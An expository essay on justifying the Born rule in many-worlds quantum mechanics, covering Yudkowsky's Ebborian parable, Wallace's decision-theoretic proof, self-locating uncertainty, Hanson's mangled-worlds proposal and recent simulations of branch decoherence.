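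*Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) openly adopts the Born rule as a postulate and uses a card game to explain what the probability is about. Somebody will certainly get the ace of spades, but the chance that I will get it may be 1/4. In the same way, every result occurs, and the probability concerns which record a later observer has. The analogy is imperfect because the four card players exist before the deal, whereas before a split there is only one Ebborian, and his "I" doesn't pick out either successor. The paper accepts that a present "I" has no unique future, so its account of probability depends mostly on the postulate.

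Ev'Hu tries to derive the square. He says that a side's reality should shrink to zero as the side gets thinner, and that squared thickness does this. Po'mi replies that plain thickness and cubed thickness do too. Besides, every side keeps splitting and so tends towards zero thickness, and it is unclear why a limit in the infinite future should affect what anyone sees now.

A reader offered a better argument about limits. Suppose we accept only that when a system is already in a state with a definite value for some quantity, measuring that quantity gives that value. We then prepare many particles, each with the 2:1 amplitudes, and treat the fraction found on the left as a single quantity to measure. As the number of particles grows, the combined state approaches one in which that fraction is definitely 4/5. With a hundred particles, about 99 percent of the total weight is on records with 70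 to 90 lefts.

This argument does pick out the square, because quantum mechanics measures the distance between states by adding squares. But no one measures infinitely many particles. With a hundred particles, the unusual records still exist in some worlds, and we can ignore them only if we already think that low weight means low probability. Po'mi's complaint about the infinite future applies here too.

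The story ends with Ha'ro's proposal that very thin sides fall apart, so one can just count the survivors. Yu'el thinks this is the only suggestion that makes the puzzle less mysterious.

### Thickness is a poor stand-in for amplitude

Under the squared-thickness rule, unlike the Born rule, the probabilities oddly depend on the order in which the sheets separate, even when the same sheets exist at the end. If the planet consists of three equally thick sheets, A, B and C, and AB first separates from C, the thicknesses are 2:1, so AB gets 4/5 and C gets 1/5. A and B then separate and get 2/5 each. If A separates from BC first, A gets 1/5, and B and C get 2/5 each.

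| How the split happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared thickness: AB from C, then A from B | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Squared thickness: A from BC, then B from C | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Squared amplitude: either order | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Amplitudes avoid this because those of distinct outcomes combine like the perpendicular sides of a right triangle. If A and B each have an amplitude of size 1, their combined amplitude has size √2, whereas two sheets of thickness 1 have a combined thickness of 2. The squared amplitudes after the first quantum split are therefore 2 and 1, so AB has a probability of 2/3, and A and B have 1/3 each after they separate. The squares add up to 3 at every stage, while on Ebbore their sum falls from 9 to 5 to 3.

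So the order of splitting makes a measurable difference on Ebbore. Experimenters could then investigate Po'mi's question about the exact moment of a split, at least when two splits happen close together. If all three sheets separated at once, symmetry would suggest a probability of 1/3 for each, and physicists would need a law for nearly simultaneous splits. In quantum mechanics, by contrast, vagueness about when worlds separate doesn't affect their weights.

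Several readers saw the problem. One argued that the square in quantum mechanics comes from the right angles between outcomes, and that beings whose world splits along a single dimension should see probabilities proportional to thickness. That rule would give each sheet 1/3, whatever the order of the splits. Another wrote that amplitude doesn't add up as a measure of size must, so thickness can't be its analogue. Others gave Yudkowsky's own answer, that he meant only to pose an analogous puzzle.

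His defence works for the incoherence problem, since an Ebborian on both sides of a split has the same trouble as a person in two quantum worlds, but it works less well for the quantitative problem. The square is arbitrary on Ebbore, while in quantum mechanics it is the one measure that further splitting leaves unchanged, as the real Hugh Everett pointed out in 1957. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) proves a related result about records that can be divided more and more finely. Its theorem is about which weights are possible, not how strongly anyone should expect a result.

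Thickness also can't be negative, so two Ebborian worlds can never cancel out, as quantum amplitudes can. In a joke about this, Yu'el sarcastically asks why the degree of existence shouldn't be a complex number, and Bo'ma says he can't imagine any evidence for that, since two events would have to be real in opposite directions and cancel out.

Yudkowsky gave cancellation more weight a few days later, in *The Born Probabilities*. He was worried that squaring is the only rule in quantum mechanics that isn't linear. He thought the Born rule might come from the way conscious observers depend on amplitudes, though its nonlinearity could suggest that it needs new physics.

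To show how, he imagines a program that prints a series of positive numbers encoding the life of a conscious being. Another program prints the same numbers with minus signs, and presumably it contains a conscious being too. Adding the two outputs gives only zeros, and a program that prints only zeros need not contain anybody. He admits the analogy is loose, but amplitude distributions in our universe can cancel, so the number of observers in a sum need not equal the number in the parts.

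This removes one objection to deriving the square from facts about observers. Two amplitudes of size 1 in the same configuration can combine to give a square of 4 if they point the same way, or 0 if they point in opposite directions. After decoherence, though, the worlds hardly overlap, and their squares add. A derivation would still have to explain why a world with twice the amplitude should count four times as much.

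### Betting on a split: Deutsch and Wallace

The story leaves out the best-known attempt to answer both problems. In 1999, David Deutsch proposed asking how a rational person would bet if they knew that every outcome would happen. Wallace turned this into a formal proof. Like De'da in the coloured rooms, he needs only that you care about all your future selves, so there doesn't have to be a fact about which one you will become.

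Suppose a particle has equal amplitudes for being on the left and on the right. One bet pays a prize if the particle is on the left, and another pays the same prize if it is on the right. If, after the payout, you erase every trace of where the particle was and keep only the prize, both bets leave the world in the same physical state, with a prize in one branch and no prize in an equally weighted branch. If you care only about the final state, you must value the bets equally.

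For unequal amplitudes, Wallace divides the heavier branch into equal pieces. His example has weights of 2/3 and 1/3, but the method also works for amplitudes of 2:1. Your future self on the left can make another measurement with four equally weighted results, none of which affects the prize. This splits the left amplitude of 2 into four amplitudes of 1, because the squares must add up to the original square (1² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 2²). A bet on the left now pays in four of five equal branches, so you should bet as if the probability of left were 4/5.

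The argument depends mainly on three premises. "State supervenience" means that your preferences depend only on the physical states your choices lead to. "Branching indifference" means that you don't care about extra branching if it changes nobody's reward. "Diachronic consistency" means that your preferences now agree with those your future selves will have.

Wallace uses them to reject world counting. Suppose a measurement has two results and you win a prize on one of them. A world counter values this bet at half the prize. If the winner then makes another two-way measurement, two of the three worlds contain a winner, so the value rises to two thirds of the prize. But the winner gains nothing from the extra measurement.

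He gives a similar answer to a rule that the philosopher David Albert proposed as a joke, in which branches count for more if you are fatter in them. Under that rule, you would want your winning selves to eat and your losing selves to diet, whatever those selves preferred. This resembles the problem with Ebborians who grow thicker after a split.

Wallace argues that you shouldn't care how many future selves win, because nobody could act on such a preference. He says branching happens at least trillions of times per second and there is no exact number of branches. This is a strong reason not to use world counting as a policy, but a weaker reason to say that the number would not matter if there were one.

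*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), later revised to cover Wallace's proof, objects that Wallace has shown only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, and that the real question is whether to accept them. Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, raises the possibility that the proof may be circular. Wallace uses decoherence to identify the branches, but treating the small remaining interference as negligible may already assume that small amplitudes have a small probability.

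An Ebborian could follow Wallace's method by cutting the thicker side of a 2:1 split into two equal slices. Two of the three equal slices would then be winners, so the rational bet would be 2/3, but Po'mi's data show 4/5. Po'mi's rule violates state supervenience, because the same three sheets have different values depending on the order of the splits. A defender of Wallace can say that Yudkowsky invented the data and that no such world is possible. That may be right, but showing it would require an argument about what people can find themselves seeing, and Wallace's proof is about how they should bet.

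### Being on a branch without knowing which

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) try to give Yu'el something to be uncertain about. Decoherence in a measuring device takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so the world has already split by the time you could register the result. For a moment there are two of you in identical states, and each can wonder which branch they are on.

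Their main premise is that this probability should depend only on the state of you and the detector, not on what happens elsewhere. Suppose Alice measures a particle with equal amplitudes for "up" and "down". One display shows the result, and another shows a heart for up and a diamond for down. In an alternative version, the second display is wired to show a diamond for up and a heart for down.

Alice and the first display, considered alone, are in the same state under both wirings, so the probability of "down" must be the same under both. Alice and the second display, considered alone, are also in the same state under both, so the probability of a heart must be the same too. But a heart means "up" under one wiring and "down" under the other, so "up" and "down" must be equally likely. When the amplitudes are unequal, Sebens and Carroll divide the heavier branch into equal pieces, as Wallace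 does, and use extra displays to show that the pieces are equally likely.

Sebens and Carroll's premise also rules out world counting. If Bob measures another particle only when Alice's result was up, two branches become three. A world counter who gave "down" a probability of 1/2 now gives it 1/3, although nothing has happened to Alice or her detector. Sebens and Carroll also show that a stronger version of the premise gives equal probabilities to ordinary duplicates within one world. That would explain why copy counting could be right for the selves in Yu'el's coloured rooms and wrong for quantum worlds. They call their premise "well-motivated but not established beyond any doubt".

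Kent (2014) asks in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* why there should be two Alices before she looks. One can write the same quantum state as one Alice multiplied by two possible detector results, or as two terms that each contain an Alice. Kent finds the single Alice more natural. Sebens and Carroll acknowledge both readings and choose to say that everything splits whenever anything does. They accept that, on this view, events in the Andromeda galaxy are almost certainly splitting people on Earth all the time.

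Kent also asks what Alice is uncertain about if the division into branches is partly a matter of convention. His question revives Porter's demand for a definite number of observers, which is harder to dismiss here because the argument needs Alice to be on one branch or another before she can tell which. Sebens and Carroll agree that before the measurement, someone who knows the full quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about. They offer rules for acting at that stage, but Yu'el's question about what to expect from the next split still has no direct answer.

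The justification of the Born rule in many-worlds is still debated, according to *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026). *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and a co-author, 2026) argues that supporters must assume the rule, deduce it or infer it from experience, and that all three approaches fail.

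## Counting the worlds that survive: Hanson's proposal and its tests, 2003 to 2026

Ha'ro also offers gentler versions of his idea that very thin sides fall apart. A thin side might flake away without ever containing people, or it might merge into a thicker one, erasing its inhabitants' memories of anything different. Yu'el likes the idea because it needs no extra postulate about degrees of reality. A simulation of Ebbore's physics would automatically produce observers who remember the right statistics.

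Ha'ro's real counterpart, Robin Hanson, calls his theory mangled worlds. It keeps the ordinary linear equation of quantum mechanics and assumes a finite number of worlds. The probability of an outcome is the fraction of surviving worlds in which it occurs.

### How a large world can wreck a small one

Physicists can track the interference that remains after decoherence with a table called a density matrix. It has an entry for each world, which gives that world's weight, and an entry for each pair of worlds, which measures the interference left between them.

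Suppose a small world has 10⁻²⁵ times the amplitude of a large one, and decoherence has cut the interference between them to 10⁻²⁰ of its maximum. If the large world's entry is 1, the small world's is 10⁻⁵⁰, and the entry for the pair is 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁻²⁵ = 10⁻⁴⁵. That is negligible next to the large world's entry but 100,000 times the small world's. Hanson argues that the large world then drives what happens in the small one, and that observers in the small world either cease to exist or come to remember the large world's events.

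For this to happen often, the weights of worlds must diverge faster than the remaining interference fades. They do diverge, because every uneven split multiplies them by different factors. After 10,000 splits weighted 3:1, two typical worlds can easily differ in weight by a factor of 10²⁰. In the models that physicists had solved by 2003, interference fell very quickly at first and then levelled off slightly above zero. But Hanson knew of no detailed calculation for surroundings that keep measuring different properties of a system, so this part of his theory is a conjecture. The claim that the disturbance would destroy human observers is also a conjecture.

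The argument uses the squared amplitude because a world's weight stays constant until it splits. *The Born Probabilities* describes weight as the amount of amplitude available to a world's own chain of cause and effect, as opposed to interference from outside. The cutoff for survival should therefore depend on weight.

### Where the cutoff has to be

Removing the small worlds doesn't give the Born rule unless the cutoff is in the right place. After ten splits, each weighted 4:1, the Born rule leads us to expect the lighter outcome twice, but most of the 1,024 worlds record it about five times.

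If we add up the worlds' weights from heaviest to lightest, the running total passes one half among the worlds with two rare outcomes, so the median of the weight lies there. If mangling destroys every world lighter than these, 56 worlds remain.

| Rare outcomes in the worlds we keep | Number of worlds | Share of total weight | Average number of rare outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 11 | 38% | 0.9 |
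| At most 2 | 56 | 68% | 1.8 |
| At most 3 | 176 | 88% | 2.6 |
| Any number | 1,024 | 100% | 5.0 |

The average of 1.8 is close to the Born value of 2, but this example only illustrates the cutoff. None of the 56 survivors has three or more rare outcomes, although the Born rule gives that a probability of 32 percent. The example also leaves out the background splits that Hanson's result depends on. He assumes that during any experiment, far more splits take place in the surroundings than anyone counts. A world with four rare outcomes can then survive if its background splits leave it heavy enough.

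When many independent splits multiply the worlds' weights, those weights form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Near the weight above which worlds hold half the total, the number of worlds heavier than a given weight is inversely proportional to that weight. Suppose these worlds split 4:1. The heavier child keeps 4/5 of its parent's weight, so it survives if the parent had at least 1.25 times the cutoff weight. The lighter child keeps 1/5, so its parent needed at least 5 times the cutoff. There are four times as many parents above 1.25 times the cutoff as above 5 times, so four times as many worlds survive on the heavier side, which is the ratio the Born rule gives.

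If the cutoff were near the middle of the list of worlds instead, the two sides would have almost equal numbers of survivors. If it were far above the median of the weight, the ratio would be more extreme than 4:1. Hanson expects the cutoff to be near the median of the weight because the weight of some worlds mangles others. In his summary for general readers, he says only that "it is not crazy to expect" this.

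The cutoff's position doesn't have to be very exact. Hanson works through an experiment with 100 measurements, each with a 70 percent chance of "up", and 10,000 similar splits in the background. The cutoff can lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 10¹⁸⁵, and most surviving worlds will still have recorded "up" between 65 and 75 percent of the time.

Hanson's *Drift-Diffusion in Mangled Worlds Quantum Mechanics* (2003, published 2006) models the worlds' sizes as a distribution that drifts and spreads, with a sharp edge where mangling occurs. The surviving worlds follow the Born rule closely but not exactly. With a great deal of background splitting, an outcome's share of the surviving worlds drops to a third of the Born value only if its weight is below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰.

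Nearly all the surviving worlds are close to being mangled, so Hanson has to assume that mangling is sudden. Otherwise, most observers would notice that their world was partly mangled. He also assumes that mangling is irreversible, because we have no records of an earlier time when our world was mangled. In his model, the number of surviving worlds can keep growing while their share of all worlds shrinks exponentially. In the parable, the Ebborians' moderator calls Ha'ro's version of the idea the most disturbing in the history of their physics.

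Ha'ro's numbers don't work, though. He proposes a cutoff with half of the total "fourth-dimensional mass" above it. If mass means thickness, Hanson's argument implies that the number of survivors is proportional to thickness, so a 2:1 split would leave twice as many on the thicker side. Po'mi observed four times as many. Ha'ro would have to use squared thickness to place the cutoff, but splitting on Ebbore conserves thickness, not its square. The proposal therefore fits quantum mechanics better than it fits Ebbore.

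### The verdicts and objections of 2008

In *The Born Probabilities*, Yudkowsky put the chance that Hanson was right at under 50 percent, and said it would be much lower if he knew of another equally reductionist explanation. When he first read the paper, he thought the mathematics wasn't beautiful enough to be true, but by the end he felt that the real answer had to be at least this normal. Hanson replied in the comments that he would put the chance of something like mangled worlds at 1/4 or 1/3.

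Yudkowsky's main objection was that, if Hanson were right, we should find ourselves in a world with close to the fewest past splits possible, and he saw no sign of this. Every split makes a world lighter, so worlds that split less often stay heavier. If one outcome leads to matter that splits more slowly, worlds with that outcome will eventually mangle nearly all the others.

Hanson had raised the problem himself in 2003, crediting Michael Weissman, and agreed that it was unclear whether the prediction held. A warm planet with air and sunlight doesn't seem to minimise decoherence, but the fair comparison is with other worlds that contain observers. Hanson added that a local test may be hard to find if most splits come from radiation that fills the universe.

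A reader thought the theory was still open to a lottery trick, similar to the copy-and-merge lottery, in which the winner splits the world many times after winning. But splitting a winning world into a trillion equal pieces gives each piece a trillionth of the weight, and only about a trillionth of the pieces survive, so the winner gains nothing. In Hanson's second model, with the same amount of background splitting as in the example above, the winner even loses about 0.02 percent. A winner who keeps causing extra splits does much worse, because the worlds that split more slowly come to dominate. It would work better to stay somewhere very quiet after winning, where the world splits more slowly.

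This reply assumes that winning and losing worlds can mangle each other and so share one cutoff. The reader had allowed for that exception but thought it would take a surprising amount of interference. Hanson calls a shared cutoff global mangling and the alternative local mangling, and he discusses both without settling which is right. If mangling is local, the winners' cutoff may fall along with their weights, and the trick could work.

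Another reader wrote that Wallace's point that there is no exact number of branches had demolished the theory. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) likewise argues that if every branch counted equally, the complexity and fluctuations of branching would make even the statistics of a measurement unpredictable. Hanson answers that entropy is also a count that depends on how one divides up the states, yet predictions about heat don't depend on those details.

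The comparison helps only if changing the division affects both outcomes alike. Dividing the "left" worlds more finely than the "right" ones would change a plain count. Near Hanson's cutoff, extra physical splits roughly cancel out, as they do for the lottery winner, so this problem affects his theory less than simple world counting. But if a theorist just decides to describe one world as two, neither becomes easier to mangle. To determine which worlds are below the cutoff, the theory needs some physical fact about how much weight belongs together in one world. Mitchell Porter made much the same complaint when he suggested that Po'mi ask Ha'ro, "How thin is thin enough?"

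The cutoff must also be the same for every outcome. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) calls this one of many "highly dubious" assumptions and notes that Hanson expects deviations from the Born rule if the cutoff varies.

The last objection is that counting still needs a postulate. A reader told Yudkowsky that somebody now has to add that the degree of existence is the number of worlds instead of their weight. If Hanson's conjectures are true, it is a fact about physics that most survivors remember Born statistics. But to conclude that we should expect such statistics, we also have to assume that we are equally likely to be in any surviving world. That assumption is more familiar than squaring an amplitude, but copy counting relies on a similar one and runs into problems when people can multiply. Hanson also doesn't explain what someone who will be in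 several surviving worlds is uncertain about before the split.

### Counting again, with worlds of equal size

In *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, Saunders (2022) revives counting without mangling. He argues that the probabilities from a counting rule should depend continuously on the quantum state, so that a tiny change in the state changes them only slightly. The old rule fails this test. If there are two worlds with different outcomes, each outcome has a probability of 1/2. Adding a third world with another outcome and an amplitude of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ hardly changes the state, but it reduces each probability to 1/3.

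Saunders instead divides the whole state into worlds of equal amplitude, much as Wallace divides the heavier branch. Weights of 4:1 might give 4 worlds and 1, or 400 and 100 if the division is finer. The total is a matter of convention, but the ratio always agrees with the Born rule. He compares this to how Ludwig Boltzmann counted the microscopic states of a gas, and says that Planck, Bose, Einstein and Dirac used the same procedure in early quantum physics.

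This is a good answer to the complaint that worlds have no definite number, since only the ratio matters. But it doesn't support Hanson's mechanism. Saunders' worlds are all the same size, so none is small enough for another to mangle, and all of them survive. The weights also determine which pieces count as equal worlds. Saunders appeals to Boltzmann to argue that this is a natural way to count, while Hanson wanted to derive the Born rule from a count that used the weights only to decide which worlds survive.

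In a different theory, a fixed number of worlds push on one another, and the Born rule follows from how densely they are packed. Hackebill and Poirier (2026), in *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology*, argue that repeated branching would break this theory if the worlds are discrete, because each split divides the existing worlds among the branches. Starting with 10³⁰ worlds, a hundred even splits would leave fewer than one per branch on average. Long before that, the worlds would be too far apart to interact in the way needed to reproduce quantum mechanics. Hanson's proposal avoids this problem because its worlds are parts of the quantum state, and their number grows with each split.

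### A simulation in which only some worlds stay separate

The closest thing to a test of Hanson's general idea is *Shearing Off the Tree* (Strasberg and Schindler, 2026), by two physicists in Barcelona who first posted their results in 2023. It simulates a toy quantum system by solving the ordinary Schrödinger equation, without deleting anything or adding the Born rule. The system has a property that can be 0 or 1. Its state space has up to 25,000 dimensions, divided between the two values, and weak random forces move the state between them.

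Strasberg and Schindler followed this property over 25 or 250 steps, leaving enough time between steps for it to settle. Each sequence of zeros and ones is a possible history. There are about 10⁷⁵ histories of 250 steps, so they grouped them by the number of ones and calculated how strongly each group interfered with the others. A group that interferes strongly can't contain stable records, so it can't contain observers who remember its statistics.

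With 25 steps and an even division of the state space, there was no clear pattern. With 250 steps, the groups of histories with close to the expected 125 ones stayed decohered, and interference rose steeply once the number was more than about one standard deviation (roughly eight ones) away. This case doesn't distinguish the Born rule from world counting, since both predict 125. The more informative case gives 80 percent of the dimensions to the value 1. World counting still predicts an even mix of zeros and ones, but the long histories that stayed decohered had about 80 percent ones, as the Born rule requires.

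The pattern depends on weak coupling. It partly survived at moderate coupling, but at very strong coupling the steps were no longer independent, and the remaining interference had no clear relation to the Born rule. Strasberg and Schindler ask whether their result could explain the Born rule in general and answer, "We are sceptical, but we do not know!" They call the toy model an arguably irrelevant model of the multiverse and admit that it is hard to picture observers inside it.

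The simulation supports one of Hanson's premises, that worlds which separate at first may not stay separate under the ordinary equation. It does not show large worlds mangling small ones. Strasberg and Schindler think an unusual history confines the state to a small part of its possibilities, where too few microscopic details remain to hide the interference.

Their result seems to differ from Hanson's theory in one respect. When 80 percent of steps should give a one, the heaviest single history has 250 ones. If the steps are independent, it has about 10³⁰ times the weight of a history with 200. Hanson says that nothing can mangle the very largest worlds, but in the simulation, histories lose their decoherence when their frequency of ones is far above or far below the expected value. This seems to depend on how unusual a history is, which its individual weight doesn't reliably indicate.

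### Deleting the small worlds outright

Martin Weidner, an economist at Oxford, comes closer to Hanson's mathematics but changes the physics. His *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) adds a rule to the Schrödinger equation that deletes any branch whose weight falls below a threshold. He compares this to a computer rounding very small numbers to zero, and suggests that nature might do something similar if it is fundamentally discrete.

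His example is a run of 1,000 measurements, each with a 20 percent chance of giving a one. Under the Born rule, the chance that the number of ones falls outside the range 100 to 300 is only about 2 in 10¹⁴. But fewer than one in 10³⁷ of the possible sequences fall within that range. If the branches keep splitting and his rule keeps deleting the lightest, the heavier sequences leave more surviving descendants. Eventually all but about 2 in 10¹⁴ of the surviving worlds are within the range.

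Since all worlds get lighter as they split, the threshold must fall over time, and at the right rate. Weidner finds that the number of survivors is proportional to the weight raised to some power, and only a power of 1 gives the Born rule. He gets close to 1 by setting the threshold at a small fraction of the average weight of the surviving worlds. If that fraction is 1 percent, the power is about 1.01, and weights of 4:1 leave survivors in a ratio of about 4.06:1. He calls this explanation a proof of concept.

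Weidner says that his mathematics is very closely related to Hanson's. Both describe sizes that drift and spread until they reach an edge, and both need the same balance between drift and spread. But Hanson places the edge near the median of the weight of all worlds, including the mangled ones, while Weidner uses only the surviving worlds to place it. Hanson's small worlds remain part of the quantum state after they lose their observers, whereas Weidner's disappear.

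Weidner's results show that counting survivors can produce the Born rule if something removes small worlds in the right way, but they give no evidence that large worlds do this. He argues that the Schrödinger equation alone can't make the number of a branch's descendants depend on its weight, because a linear equation treats a faint branch exactly like a strong one. Hanson avoids this problem by arguing that stray amplitude from a larger world can end up in the same configurations as a faint branch and swamp it. The faint part still evolves as it would have alone, so Hanson has to show that no observer remains in the sum of the two amplitudes.

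Weidner also considers Charles Sebens's worry about theories in which branches form and are later destroyed. If most observers live in doomed branches, our long survival is evidence against such a theory. Weidner replies that his branches vanish too quickly to have histories of their own. This reply is in tension with his 1,000 measurements, where the Born proportions appear only after much further branching. Hanson has the same difficulty, since he allows worlds with the wrong statistics to last for a while before larger ones mangle them.

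The physicist Lev Vaidman worries that removing small worlds could make it possible to send signals faster than light. *All is Psi* (2016) argues that the chances of finding a particle in each possible place must add up to 1, so if someone could change the chance in one place, the chance somewhere else would change too. With enough particles, that could carry a message, so the only safe rule depends only on the local weight. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) raises a similar objection to a repaired version of plain branch counting.

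Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and have particles that always give matching results. Bob arranges for his surroundings to split many times whenever he gets "up". If this pushes more "up" worlds below the cutoff, Alice will see "up" less often and can tell what Bob has done. If the number of surviving worlds is exactly proportional to weight, Bob's extra splits don't change what Alice sees. A brief burst of splitting would therefore send at most a very faint signal. But if Bob's "up" worlds keep splitting faster, the problem that Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed in 2008 returns, and the slower "down" worlds could eventually make up most of the survivors for Alice as well.

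Vaidman (2025) avoids the danger in *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation* by deriving the Born rule from assumptions about self-location instead of from a count of surviving worlds. Weidner says the possibility of signalling needs further study.
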